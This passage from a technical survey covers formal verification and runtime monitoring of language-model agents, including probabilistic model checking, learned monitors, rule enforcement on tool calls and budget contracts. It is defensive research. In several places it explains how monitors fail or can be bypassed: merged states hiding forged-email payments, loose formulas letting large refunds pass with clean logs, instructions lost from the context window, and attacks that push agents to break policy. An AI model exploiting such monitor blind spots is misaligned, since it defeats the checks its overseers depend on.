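Another way to get a fixed strategy is to have the language model design one in advance. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), a language model writes the weights of a small neural network, which then chooses the actions. The network's inputs are whole numbers that describe the state, and it takes the action with the highest output.

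Such a network can represent exact rules. Its basic operation is relu(x) = max(0, x), and for any whole number f, the difference

relu(f − c + 1) − relu(f − c)

is 1 if f ≥ c and 0 otherwise. A few of these steps are enough to encode a rule such as "refuel if there are fewer than 4 units left". Storm then checks the chain that the network produces. If it violates the requirement, the language model gets the computed probability and some sample decisions, and edits the weights.

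Gross tested two much stronger language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, on a frozen lake, a taxi that has to complete two jobs, and a stock market. In all 18 runs, the first network already achieved the best possible probability, which is 0.822 for crossing the lake and 1 for the other two tasks.

Some of these networks were much less reliable on a longer task. When Gross checked the six taxi networks on three jobs instead of two, four completed all three with probability 1 and two with probability 0. The two-job check could not have revealed this because it ends when the second job is done.

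In another test, the taxi had to finish two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on less than 4 units of fuel. All six runs eventually produced a network that did so with probability 1. In one run, the first network met the requirement although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states. The language model then used a list of the network's mistakes to correct it, which raised the share to 98.4%. But the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0, because one of the remaining mistakes was in a state critical to the requirement. One round of feedback from Storm repaired the network. Whole sequences of decisions therefore need checking even when a network scores well on individual ones.

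Because the network's weights stay fixed, the result remains valid even if the language model changes later. But the result applies only to the network, not to the language model. The network also needs complete rules and numerical inputs, which an agent that reads payment requests in free text doesn't have.

### Checking the text itself

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution, so the answer is a run of a Markov chain in which each state is the text written so far. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, build a reduced version of this chain. At each step, they keep the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen share α, but never more than k tokens. Other continuations go into a catch-all state where the run ends. A scoring function labels each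 text, for example by counting male and female words, and Storm computes the probability of reaching a text with a given label.

One of their checks covered the next five tokens after "The player won because", with α = 0.8 and k = 15. For Mistral 7B, the chain had about 255,000 states and the check took more than 13 hours. The computed probability that the text leans male was 0.037, but this is only a lower bound. If each step keeps exactly 80% of the probability, five steps keep 0.8⁵ = 33%, and the other 67% ends in catch-all states, where the text could have gone either way.

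This method can answer questions about short pieces of text, such as whether a language model will continue a famous novel word for word. It doesn't suit tool calls, because a payment order can easily take 30 tokens and the text does not determine what happens after the bank receives it. The chains for the taxi and the lake are small because they treat all texts that lead to the same action as one.

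### Learning a chain from traces

When nobody knows the rules of the environment, the modeller can record what the agent does and fit a chain to the recordings. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses such a chain for a runtime monitor, a program that watches the agent and intervenes when the risk becomes too high. One of its examples is a household robot that must not stay out of the kitchen too long while the stove is on.

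1. *Choose the facts.* An expert defines the unsafe situation and the facts needed to recognise it. Here they are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether its time away has reached the limit.
2. *Form abstract states.* Each combination of true and false is a state, so three facts give at most eight. The expert rules out impossible states and transitions.
3. *Count transitions.* In the recorded runs, or traces, the program counts how often each state follows each other state. With the stove off and the robot in the kitchen, for example, the estimated probability that the stove is on next is 31/184, or 17%.
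4. *Smooth the counts.* The program adds 1 to the count of every possible transition, so that an event it has never seen does not get probability 0.
5. *Check the sample size.* A formula gives the number of visits to each state that is enough for a chosen accuracy.
6. *Set a threshold.* While the agent runs, the monitor looks up the probability of staying safe from the current state. If this is below a threshold θ, it intervenes.

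Smoothing matters when there are few traces. Suppose 30 plain calls by the caller include 21 successes, 8 retries and 1 case of harm. The smoothed probabilities are 22/33, 9/33 and 2/33, so a caller that retries until the task closes causes harm with probability 2/24 = 0.083. The raw counts give 1/22 = 0.045, and the true value is 0.067. There is a 21% chance that 30 plain calls include no harm, and without smoothing the chain would then give the caller a zero probability of causing harm.

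The formula in step 5 requires, for each state, at least

(1.1 B)² · (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ′) · [¼ − (m − ⅔ε)²]

visits. The computed probability is then within ε of the true one with confidence 1 − δ. Here δ′ is δ divided by the number of states, and m is the largest distance between ½ and the observed frequency of any next state. B measures how much small errors in single transitions can grow over a whole run.

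For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Wang and colleagues calculate that the household tasks need between 530 and about 100,000 traces. In their driving tests, B is at least ten million because the car rarely leaves its current abstract state, which makes the bound useless. A weaker guarantee, which covers only the property being checked and doesn't use smoothing, needs 185 to 1,016 traces. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that neither guarantee applies to their results, because they used 30 traces per scenario. Even with enough traces, an ε of 0.1 would be too coarse to distinguish a risk of 1% from one of 10%.

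### How well the monitor worked

The driving tests used Apollo, a self-driving system made of neural networks and hand-written code. It contains no language model, so these tests show only how the monitor performs. The table gives the number of seconds between the first warning and the violation in seven scenarios. A higher θ makes the monitor stricter.

| Violation | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
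|---|---|---|---|
| Not stopping at a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Not stopping at a red light, scenario 1 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| Not stopping at a red light, scenario 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Not stopping at a red light, scenario 3 | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| Collision, scenario 1 | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Collision, scenario 2 | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Not yielding in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
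| False alarms on safe drives | 0% | 75% | 100% |

At the threshold that produced no false alarms, the monitor warned up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, but three of its seven warnings came less than a second before. The shortest warning time was 0.01 seconds, less than the 0.1 seconds the monitor takes to compute. The 38.66-second warning has little value, because at θ = 0.7 the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive.

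In the household tests, the agent was a language model, GPT-4o mini. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a description of the risk to its prompt and let it continue. The last column divides unsafe runs by completed tasks:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Unsafe runs per 100 completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% | 68 |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 60 |
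| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 52 |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 26 |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 25 |
| Prompt again, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 29 |

Prompting again reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the completed tasks. It was safer and more productive than stopping at θ = 0.5. The strictest stopping rule reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but much of this came from the agent doing less. Per completed task, the reduction was 64%, only slightly more than the 57% from prompting again.

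Computing a probability took 430 milliseconds on average, but the monitor can compute the probabilities for every abstract state in advance and look them up when needed. With 32 states, this kept the delay below 50 milliseconds per decision.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and describes runtime monitoring as the most mature way to enforce safety on language-model agents, but with guarantees that cover only single steps or short stretches of a run. The review gives seven of the field's nine main claims its lowest certainty rating because each of those seven rests on one or two studies in narrow settings.

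### Separating the agent's choices from the tools' results

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) learns a Markov decision process, which, unlike ProbGuard's chain, distinguishes the agent's choices from what happens to it. Tool calls are the actions, and their results are random. Developers list the states in a configuration file. While the agent works, the program updates the observed frequencies, and Storm regularly recomputes quantities such as the highest probability of success or the lowest expected number of steps. The paper's example is RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs with 14 tools. AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and the paper does not measure whether its warnings are accurate.

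The highest probability of success assumes the best possible choices, which the observed agent may not make. Suppose the caller and the reviewer act as one agent that makes plain calls 90% of the time and reviewed calls 10% of the time. It succeeds with probability 0.71/0.756 = 0.939. The learned decision process contains both actions, so Storm returns 0.988, the probability of success if the agent always chose reviewed calls. Predicting what this agent will do also requires the recorded frequencies of its choices, which turn the decision process back into a chain.

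The separation helps when the language model changes, because some estimates, such as how often a search tool times out, remain valid. Estimates of tools' success rates may not, because success also depends on the arguments the language model writes.

### When different histories share one state

ProbGuard and AgentGuard both assume that the present abstract state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Suppose the caller takes the payee's account number from the customer's record in half of all runs and from an incoming email in the other half. The payment causes harm with probability 1% if the number comes from the record and 30% if it comes from the email, which may be forged. If the chosen facts include only that the order is ready, both histories lead to the same state, and the learned chain gives a risk of 15.5% for both.

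A monitor that intervenes when the risk exceeds 10% then stops every order, and one with a 20% threshold stops none. If the state also recorded where the number came from, the monitor could stop only the email-based orders, which cause 97% of the harm.

Collecting more traces only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong figure. After about 1,260 orders, a 95% interval runs from 13.5% to 17.5% and contains neither true rate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers sampling error but not a poor choice of facts. The average also holds only for the mix of histories in the traces. If 90% of account numbers start to come from emails, the average rises to 27.1%, and an attacker who can send emails can make sure the agent faces the dangerous case.

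A modeller who suspects such an omission can split the traces by the missing fact and compare the rates of harm. A few dozen runs of each kind are usually enough to distinguish a 1% rate from a 30% rate, but distinguishing 3% from 7% takes about 460 of each. The comparison works only if someone has thought of the fact and the traces contain it.

Sometimes the monitor cannot observe the missing fact but can find evidence about it. *Runtime Monitoring for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) studies how to estimate the risk of a hidden state from a series of observations. Suppose the payee's name fails to match the account in 60% of orders based on emails and 10% of the others. After a mismatch, the chance that the number came from an email rises from 50% to 86%, and the risk rises from 15.5% to 26%. Without a mismatch, the risk falls to 10%. Estimating the risk this way requires a model that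 already includes the hidden states.

### Context windows, updates and other agents

A language model's next answer depends on all the text in its context window (the amount of text it can process at once), so in principle this text is a perfect state. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>5000</sup> different texts of just 1,000 tokens, so the modeller must merge most of them into shared states.

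When a long task fills the context window, the surrounding software typically drops or summarises older text. An instruction to have every payment reviewed may be lost this way, and the agent may then stop asking for reviews even though none of the facts chosen for the model has changed. A chain learned from short test runs does not include this change in behaviour. It helps to record whether the important instructions are still in the window.

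Updates can change the agent's behaviour in every state at once. Gross notes that language models offered as cloud services may change over time, and that their answers can vary even at settings meant to keep them the same. The tools can change too, since the Model Context Protocol lets a server alter its tool list at any time.

A chain learned from a system of several agents reflects how all of them behaved during the recording. If the reviewer checked every call, the chain can't be used to predict what happens when the reviewer stops checking. A guarantee that holds whatever the reviewer does requires a stochastic game, built from traces that record each agent's action and cover every relevant combination of actions. Koohestani leaves stochastic games to future work.

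Agents built on the same language model may also make the same mistakes. If two checkers each miss 5% of bad orders, both will miss the same order in 0.25% of cases if their mistakes are independent, but in up to 5% if the same wording misleads both. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) computes upper limits on the probability of a violation that hold however the errors are correlated. In this example, the limit would be 5%.

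### Richer states, intervals and relearning

Adding facts can separate merged histories, but each one can double the number of states. Thirty ten-step traces contain 300 transitions in total. With five facts, there are 32 states and an average of about nine transitions per state. With ten facts, there are 1,024 states and an average of fewer than one. *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to help choose the abstraction and then learns a probabilistic model from the agent's traces. This saves the manual work that AgentGuard requires, but it does not guarantee that the chosen facts are sufficient.

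Intervals can make up for a missing fact if they are wide enough. An interval based only on sampling error would, as above, exclude both true rates. If the modeller instead allows any risk from 1% to 30%, the worst-case analysis for interval models also covers dependence on the past, because the risk can take a different value at each visit. However, the analysis then treats every order as a 30% risk, including those based on the customer's record.

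The usual response to an agent update is to relearn the checkable model. AgentGuard keeps updating its counts, but old observations can hide a recent change. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs caused harm before an update, and the true rate then rises from 1% to 5%. After 100 more runs with 5 cases of harm, the combined estimate is only 1.4%. Discarding the old runs gives the correct estimate of 5%, but the 95% interval is wide, from 1.6% to 11.3%. A more cautious operator can collect the new traces in a test environment and keep the old version in use until the interval is narrow enough.

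## Turning written policies into rules and enforcing them on tool calls

A program can enforce a rule on an agent without any model of how the agent behaves, by comparing each proposed tool call with the rule and blocking any call that breaks it. Suppose a shop's policy for its customer-service agent reads "no refund above 100 euros without approval, and no more than 20 calls per task". Someone has to turn this sentence into a formula, which a program can then turn into a check.

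### From a sentence to a check

The formula may use only facts that a program can decide before each call. Let *large* be true if the agent is about to refund more than 100 euros. Let *pending* be true if a person has given an approval that is still unused, and let n be the number of calls in the task, including the one about to happen. The policy becomes

G ((*large* → *pending*) ∧ n ≤ 20)

A finite automaton can keep track of this. The part for approvals is:

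| State | A person approves | Refund of 100 euros or less | Refund above 100 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| no approval pending | approval pending | no change | violated |
| approval pending | no change | no change | no approval pending |

To count the calls as well, the automaton needs a copy of these two states for every count from 0 to 20. That makes 42 states, plus one for "violated". Before each call, the monitor looks up the state the call would lead to and blocks the call if that state is "violated". If the agent refunds 80 euros and then tries to refund 250, the monitor blocks the second refund. Once a person approves, the agent can refund the 250 euros, but this uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks a further 120-euro refund.

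### Where the wording changes the formula

The same sentence also fits other formulas. An approval might cover one refund or the rest of the task, and the 100 euros might apply to each refund or to their total. For the total, let *over* be true if the refund would bring the task's total above 100 euros. The table shows what a monitor does in three short runs:

| Meaning | Formula | 60, then 60 | Approval, 250, 250 | 250, then approval |
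|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each large refund needs its own approval | G (*large* → *pending*) | allows both | blocks the second | blocks the refund |
| One approval covers the rest of the task | *approved* R ¬*large* | allows both | allows both | blocks the refund |
| Refunds count together | G (*over* → *pending*) | blocks the second | blocks the second | blocks the refund |
| Approval may come afterwards | G (*large* → F *approved*) | allows both | allows both | allows the refund |

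The formula in the bottom row can never block anything, because an approval might still come later. A missing approval can only be confirmed at the end of the run, after the money has been paid out.

It is easy to reverse the order of two events when translating a policy into a formula. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) lists a "deploy approval" rule among its example policies, but the printed formula requires an approval to follow each deployment. A team that always deploys first and asks for approval afterwards would satisfy it. *Agentproof* also reports that none of its 15 policies needed an operator for past events, although "approval must come first" is naturally a condition on the past.

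The limit of 20 calls is ambiguous too. If the agent hands work to two sub-agents, the three could share 20 calls or get 20 each, for a total of 60.

Requirements about what agents can achieve have a similar ambiguity. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area". This can mean that each rover can stay safe whatever the others do, which takes one ATL formula per rover, or that the rovers can keep everyone safe as a coalition. The individual reading is stronger, because rovers that can each stay safe alone can all stay safe at once by following their separate strategies. The coalition reading can hold when the individual one does not, for example on a narrow ridge where one rover can push another off. Verifying the coalition formula therefore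 does not show that a rover can stay safe if its partners malfunction.

### How often language models find the right formula

Writing such formulas takes training, so several groups have tried leaving it to language models. For the study by Aruta and colleagues, two experts wrote 1,100 English requirements and their translations into ATL or ATL\*, an extension in which temporal operators combine freely. Many of the sentences are deliberately ambiguous, and where two readings are possible, a correct translation has to give both. The table shows the percentage of correct translations on 218 test sentences:

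| Model | Instructions only | With examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.4 | 85.6 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.1 | 84.3 | not tested |
| Qwen-Coder 7B | 29.8 | 46.3 | 84.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 27.5 | 41.7 | 81.8 |
| Qwen 3B | 15.1 | 36.7 | 80.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9 | 34.9 | 76.6 |

The best systems are effectively tied, given a sampling error of about six percentage points. After fine-tuning on 765 sentences, a small model performed as well as GPT-5.4, and it can run on a company's own machines, which matters if the requirements are confidential. Even the best system got about one sentence in seven wrong. If errors were independent, it would translate a policy of ten rules without a mistake only 21% of the time. The test does not cover requirements with probabilities or budgets, such as "with probability at least 0.95 on four credits".

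Older results were much worse. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark for PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations had the right meaning. The tasks differ, so progress accounts for only part of the gap.

Correctness is difficult to measure because a good translation may use different names for the same facts. When GPT-5.4 was given no examples, only 21.3% of its translations matched the experts' formulas exactly, and another language model had to judge the rest. The reported figures come from Llama-3.3-70B, which agreed with human experts in 81.8% of the cases they audited. Llama accepted 85.6% of the translations GPT-5.4 produced with examples. GPT-5.4 accepted only 63.4% of them when it was the judge, mostly because it rejected harmless changes such as "patient discharged" for "discharged". Where the two strictest judges rejected a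 translation that Llama accepted, the experts sided with Llama 160 times and with the strict judges 26 times. The 85.6% figure is therefore closer to the truth, but probably slightly too high.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, also tested rules written by a model. Their system runs a rule's check whenever a specified event occurs, and they had OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, write rules for three kinds of agent. On new cases, the rules caught 87.26% of risky programs and prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios. For household robots, 95.56% of the rules' interventions were justified, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the hazards. The paper also gives 95.56% as the share of risky cases caught, which contradicts the lower figure. Some rules were too narrow, such as one for sensitive files that covered only those named in the examples and one for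 driving in fog that limited speed only in the fast lane. Others were too broad, such as one that banned all pouring and so stopped the robot from watering plants.

Rules that block too much are usually noticed because customers complain about refunds they should have received, but rules that block too little can go unnoticed because the monitor lets the calls through and records no violation. For example, if the formula lets one approval cover the rest of the task, an agent with approval for 120 euros can pay out ten refunds of 500 euros each, and the log will show full compliance. Proving that the system satisfies the formula would not reveal the mistake, because the formula itself is wrong.

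### Asking questions and splitting rules

One remedy is to ask the policy's author what the sentence means. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) does this by having a language model list the ambiguities in a draft rule and ask the user about them. The answers become explicit requirements. For the refund policy, the model could show the user the three short runs in the table above and ask which refunds should go through, which the user could answer without knowing logic. When no user is available, a language model picks the reading it finds most plausible, which may be wrong.

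Miculicich and colleagues added the parts of their system one at a time and measured how often attacks on an agent succeeded. The success rate fell from 53.5% with no defence to 9.97% with a first draft of the policy, and to 0% after further steps that included the search for ambiguities. This is indirect evidence that clarification helps, because the test measured successful attacks rather than whether the formulas were correct.

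Another remedy is to split a policy into parts and translate each separately. The refund policy splits cleanly into a rule about approvals and a rule about the number of calls, and a person can check each with a few examples. Rules about order are harder to split. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* that joining pairwise rules can forbid more than the original did. For example, "log in, then get approval, before any refund" might become "approval before refund" and "login before approval". The second rule also forbids approval without a login in tasks that involve no refund.

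### Checking calls while the agent runs

An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For the refund policy, the trigger would be a call to the refund tool, and the condition would be that the amount exceeds 100 euros and no approval is pending. The response can be to stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a prepared action or have the language model reconsider. The system can intervene before an action, after its result arrives and when the agent declares the task finished.

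With hand-written rules, household robots carried out no hazardous tasks in any of ten categories. Without rules, they completed up to 78.57% of the hazardous tasks in a category. The rules lowered the share of safe tasks they completed only from 58.62% to 54.26%. The driving agent obeyed the law in all eight scenarios. Checking a condition took one to three milliseconds, while the tasks took about 10 to 25 seconds.

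Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec stopped more than 90% of unsafe programs. In response to 750 risky instructions, the code agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79%). In two categories, totaling 58 programs, the agent had not produced the requested flaw, so there was nothing to flag. Excluding those programs, the rules flagged 91%. Human inspectors then let 17% of the flagged programs run because they found them harmless.

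Agent-C, the system of Kamath and colleagues, checks rules while the language model is still writing a tool call. Its rules can state that one call must come before or after another, and can refer to the calls' arguments and to data such as who owns an order. The approval rule for refunds could be

Before(refund(order = o, amount = a), a > 100, approve(order = p), o == p)

The rule requires at least one earlier approval for the same order, so one approval covers every later refund on that order. A shop that wants a separate approval for each refund has to give each refund its own identifier.

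For each proposed call, Agent-C takes these steps:

1. It adds the call to the record of the run so far.
2. It asks Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, whether any continuation of this record could satisfy all the rules.
3. If so, the call goes ahead. If not, Agent-C discards the offending text and has the model write something else.
4. After too many failed attempts, it records an error for the model to read.

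Commercial models do not expose the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so for these models it has to request a whole new call. With a small open model, this reduced the share of retail tasks completed from 42.1% to 36.5%.

The tests used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, with another language model playing the customer. Below, "conforming" is the percentage of tasks in which the agent followed the policy, and "completed" is the percentage in which it both followed the policy and completed the task correctly.

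| Agent and tasks | Conforming, no checks | Completed, no checks | Conforming, Agent-C | Completed, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0 | 76.5 | 100 | 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 | 42.0 | 100 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9 | 71.0 | 100 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 | 38.0 | 100 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3 32B, retail | 37.7 | 25.5 | 100 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3 32B, airline | 35.3 | 17.3 | 100 | 35.8 |

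In 17 further retail tasks, the customer tried to make the agent break the policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke it in 29% of these tasks without checks and in none with them. With AgentSpec rules for the same policies, Qwen3 32B followed the policies in 84.1% of retail tasks and completed 37.4%. On airline tasks, it followed them in only 79.3% but completed 38.7%, slightly more than with Agent-C.

Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the retail rules from the policy text. A small agent did exactly as well with these rules as with the hand-written ones. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one policy and one agent.

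### Proving the policy code in advance

VeriGuard does most of its work before the agent starts. A language model writes a short policy function in Python, together with conditions on its inputs and results. The program Nagini then tries to prove that the function meets the conditions for every possible input. For refunds, the function might take an amount and whether it was approved, and the condition would be that it never returns "allow" for an unapproved amount above 100. If the proof fails, the language model gets the error and revises the code.

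While the agent runs, another language model reads the agent's data and fills in the function's arguments. If that model reads "1.200 euros" as 1.2, the proven function correctly allows a refund of 1.2 euros, but the agent refunds 1,200 euros.

Miculicich and colleagues compared several responses to a violation, using an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash and averaging over four kinds of attack:

| Response | Successful attacks (%) | Completed tasks (%) |
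|---|---|---|
| No defence | 51.9 | 42.1 |
| End the task | 0 | 0 |
| Block the whole action | 0 | 38.1 |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0 | 44.6 |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9 | 62.1 |
| Block the tool call and ask for a new plan | 0 | 63.3 |

Blocking the tool call and asking the agent for a new plan restored its normal performance, which was 61.7% of tasks completed without any attack. An explanation alone was not enough for safety, because the agent could ignore it.

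### Checking the workflow before anything runs

Many agents follow a workflow graph, whose nodes are steps such as a model's answer, a tool call or a human decision. Agentproof extracts this graph from programs written with four common frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK. It then runs six checks on the graph's structure, such as whether every step can reach an exit. To test whether an agent can issue refunds without human approval, it deletes the human decision steps and looks for a remaining path to the refund tool.

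It can also combine the graph with an automaton like the one for the refund policy and search every pair of graph node and automaton state. A 12-node graph and the 43 automaton states above give at most 516 pairs.

However, the graph does not contain refund amounts. If the workflow sends small refunds straight to the tool and large ones to a person, Agentproof treats both branches as possible for any refund and reports an unapproved path. The developer can avoid this false alarm by giving large refunds their own tool. The call limit is harder to check because the graph allows any number of rounds through a loop. Any loop that contains a tool call therefore fails, and a monitor has to count the calls at run time.

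Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 small workflows that they wrote themselves, some with deliberate defects. It found structural defects in five and reported that ten had no human step, though some of those ten arguably didn't need one. These results show that the checks work but don't measure how common such defects are in practice. In LangGraph programs, Agentproof recognises a human step by the word "human" in its name, so a misnamed step can cause a false alarm or hide a missing approval.

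A workflow can also be wrong because a step lacks the information it needs. *Lean4Agent* (2026) checks that earlier steps establish what each later step requires. Its proofs assume only that a language model given suitable inputs can produce the specified result, not that it always will.

### Contracts for budgets

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, describe a team whose two agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. To prevent this, they propose that every agent should work under a contract with seven parts. For the refund agent, it might contain:

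| Part | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | inputs | a customer's request and order number |
| O | outputs and their minimum quality | a decision with reasons |
| S | permitted skills and tools | order search, refunds |
| R | resource limits | 20 calls and 50,000 tokens |
| T | start and maximum duration | ten minutes from the request |
| Φ | weighted success criteria | refund settled, customer informed |
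| Ψ | reasons to end the contract | limit reached, time over, cancellation |

The contract is fulfilled when the total weight of the satisfied criteria reaches a chosen threshold. A safety rule should not be one of these criteria, because success on the others could outweigh a violation. The definitions are also inconsistent about the resource limit. One allows resource use to equal the budget, but another counts the contract as violated when that happens, so a task that finishes with its twentieth call would both keep and break a limit of 20.

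When an agent delegates work, the budgets of its sub-agents must not total more than its own. An agent with 20 calls could give 9 to one sub-agent and 8 to another and keep 3 in reserve. Unused calls return to the common pool. A contract enforces the link between the two budgets, which is missing from a budget-logic formula with fixed allowances.

Calls are easy to limit because the monitor can count each one before it runs. The number of tokens in an answer is known only once the language model has finished, so a call can exceed the token budget and the monitor can only stop the next one. To make the token limit strict, the monitor would have to refuse any call whose longest permitted answer could exceed the remaining budget.

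Ye and Tan ran four experiments:

| Experiment | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 70 programming problems | 50,000 tokens and 3 rounds, or no token limit and 6 rounds | 3,461 tokens on average instead of 34,606; 52.9% solved instead of 60.0% |
| 50 research reports by three agents | divided budget, or none | no delegation exceeded the parent's budget |
| 50 logic puzzles | three levels of time and reasoning effort | 70%, 76% and 86% solved |
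| 24 crisis messages | quality threshold and limited rounds, or neither | 23% fewer tokens, similar quality |

The token limit probably explains little of the 90% saving in the first experiment, since the average run used only 7% of the limit. The agents with a contract also had fewer rounds and received updates on their remaining budget. They solved 37 problems, compared with 42 for the agents without a contract, a difference that was not statistically significant but could still be real. In the research experiment, one agent used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000 before the monitor stopped it.

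### What is proved and what is measured

All five systems come with measurements, but they differ in what is certain without them:

| System | What is certain | Under what conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | a rule responds whenever its condition evaluates to true | the condition recognises every dangerous case |
| Agent-C | no call makes the rules impossible to satisfy, and every run that ends normally satisfies them | the rules are right, and no other process changes the data during the run |
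| VeriGuard | the policy function meets its conditions for every input | the conditions are right, and a language model reads the inputs correctly |
| Agentproof | no path through the graph violates the rule | the extracted graph is complete and does not change |
| Agent Contracts | the number of calls and the delegated budgets stay within their limits | every call and delegation passes through the monitor |

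The guarantees for Agent-C, VeriGuard and Agentproof rest on mathematical proofs. The other two guarantees follow from how the monitor works. None of them covers how many tasks the agent completes, how many attacks succeed or how many tokens it saves.

A proof may also contribute little to the measured result. In VeriGuard's tests, the attack success rate had already fallen to 0% before the proof step. A simpler defence, which asked a language model directly whether each action complied with the policy, also reached 0%, but the Gemini 2.5 Flash agent then completed only 40.2% of tasks instead of 63.3%. The proof does, however, cover inputs that no test tried.

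### Safe steps and safe completion

Dantas and colleagues recommend judging enforcement by the safe success rate, the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking a rule. In one study they review, checks blocked most unsafe actions, but agents completed few tasks both correctly and safely. The same problem was milder for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on airline tasks, where Agent-C raised conformance by 30 percentage points but safe completion by only 1.5. Most of the runs that would have broken the policy therefore followed it but failed to complete the task.

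A monitor checks whether the next step is allowed, but finishing a task safely requires a strategy. Suppose a monitor lets the caller's payment orders through only if the reviewer checks them. This keeps the probability of harm at or below 0.012, but if the reviewer never checks an order, the monitor blocks every order and the task never finishes.

Agent-C looks further ahead by checking whether some continuation could satisfy all the rules. In ATL terms, however, this check puts the customer, the tools and chance in the agent's coalition. If a rule requires the customer to confirm a change afterwards, a suitable continuation exists, but the agent cannot force the customer to confirm. ProbGuard's monitor accounts for chance, but it estimates the risk of a violation, not the probability of finishing the task.

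Blocking a step can even cause harm. Suppose the refund agent cancels an order with its twentieth call. The refund would be call 21, so the monitor blocks it, and the customer has neither the goods nor the money. A check of strategies would ask before the cancellation whether the agent can still complete the refund with the calls it has left:

⟨⟨agent<sup>r</sup>⟩⟩ P≥0.95 [F *refunded*]

where r is the number of calls that remain after the cancellation. If each refund call fails with probability 0.25 and the agent can simply repeat it, the probability of success is 0.75 with one call left, 0.938 with two and 0.984 with three. The agent may therefore cancel an order with its seventeenth call at the latest. A simple monitor can enforce that rule, but finding the number 17 takes a model of how often refunds fail.

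## How large a system can be checked

A very small model is enough to find the refund agent's last safe call, because only the number of remaining calls matters. Models of most systems have to include more facts, agents and kinds of budget, and each addition multiplies the model's size.

### What makes a model grow

A model with 20 yes-or-no facts can have 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 states. If ten agents choose among three actions each, every state has 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 joint actions, so the model can have about 62 billion combinations of state and joint action. The number of joint actions also slowed down Nguyen and Rakib's check with 13 firefighters.

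Budgets multiply the number of states again. Suppose an agent may use 100,000 tokens, 50 calls and 600 seconds. The remaining budget can then take 100,001 × 51 × 601 values, so each state becomes about 3.07 billion states. Counting tokens in thousands reduces this to 101 × 51 × 601, or about 3.1 million. Combined with the 20 facts, this still gives up to 3.2 trillion states, and storing one eight-byte number for each would take 26 terabytes.

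These figures are upper limits, because many combinations can never occur. Suppose every call uses between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens and takes between 5 and 10 seconds, and nothing else uses tokens or time. Then an agent that has made ten calls can't have used 90,000 tokens. Only about 380,000 of the 3.1 million balances are possible, and a program that builds the model step by step from the initial state never creates the others.

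### Rounding in the safe direction

As in RB-ATL, the modeller has to round each action's resource use up and the budget down. Suppose each call uses 2,100 tokens, so that 100,000 tokens cover 47 calls. Rounding to the nearest thousand would count each call as 2,000 tokens and allow 50 calls, which would use 105,000. Rounding up counts each call as 3,000 tokens and allows 33 calls. This is safe, but a task that needs, say, 40 calls may be judged impossible even though the budget covers it. Counting in hundreds gives the correct 47, but the model then has ten times as many balances.

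If actions can also produce resources, the modeller has to round the amounts produced down. To check that an attacker cannot do something within a budget, the modeller reverses the rounding, so that the attacker's resource use is rounded down and its budget is rounded up. If a hijacked agent in the model cannot steal the data with 50 calls, it cannot do so with 47 either.

### Solvers and real tasks

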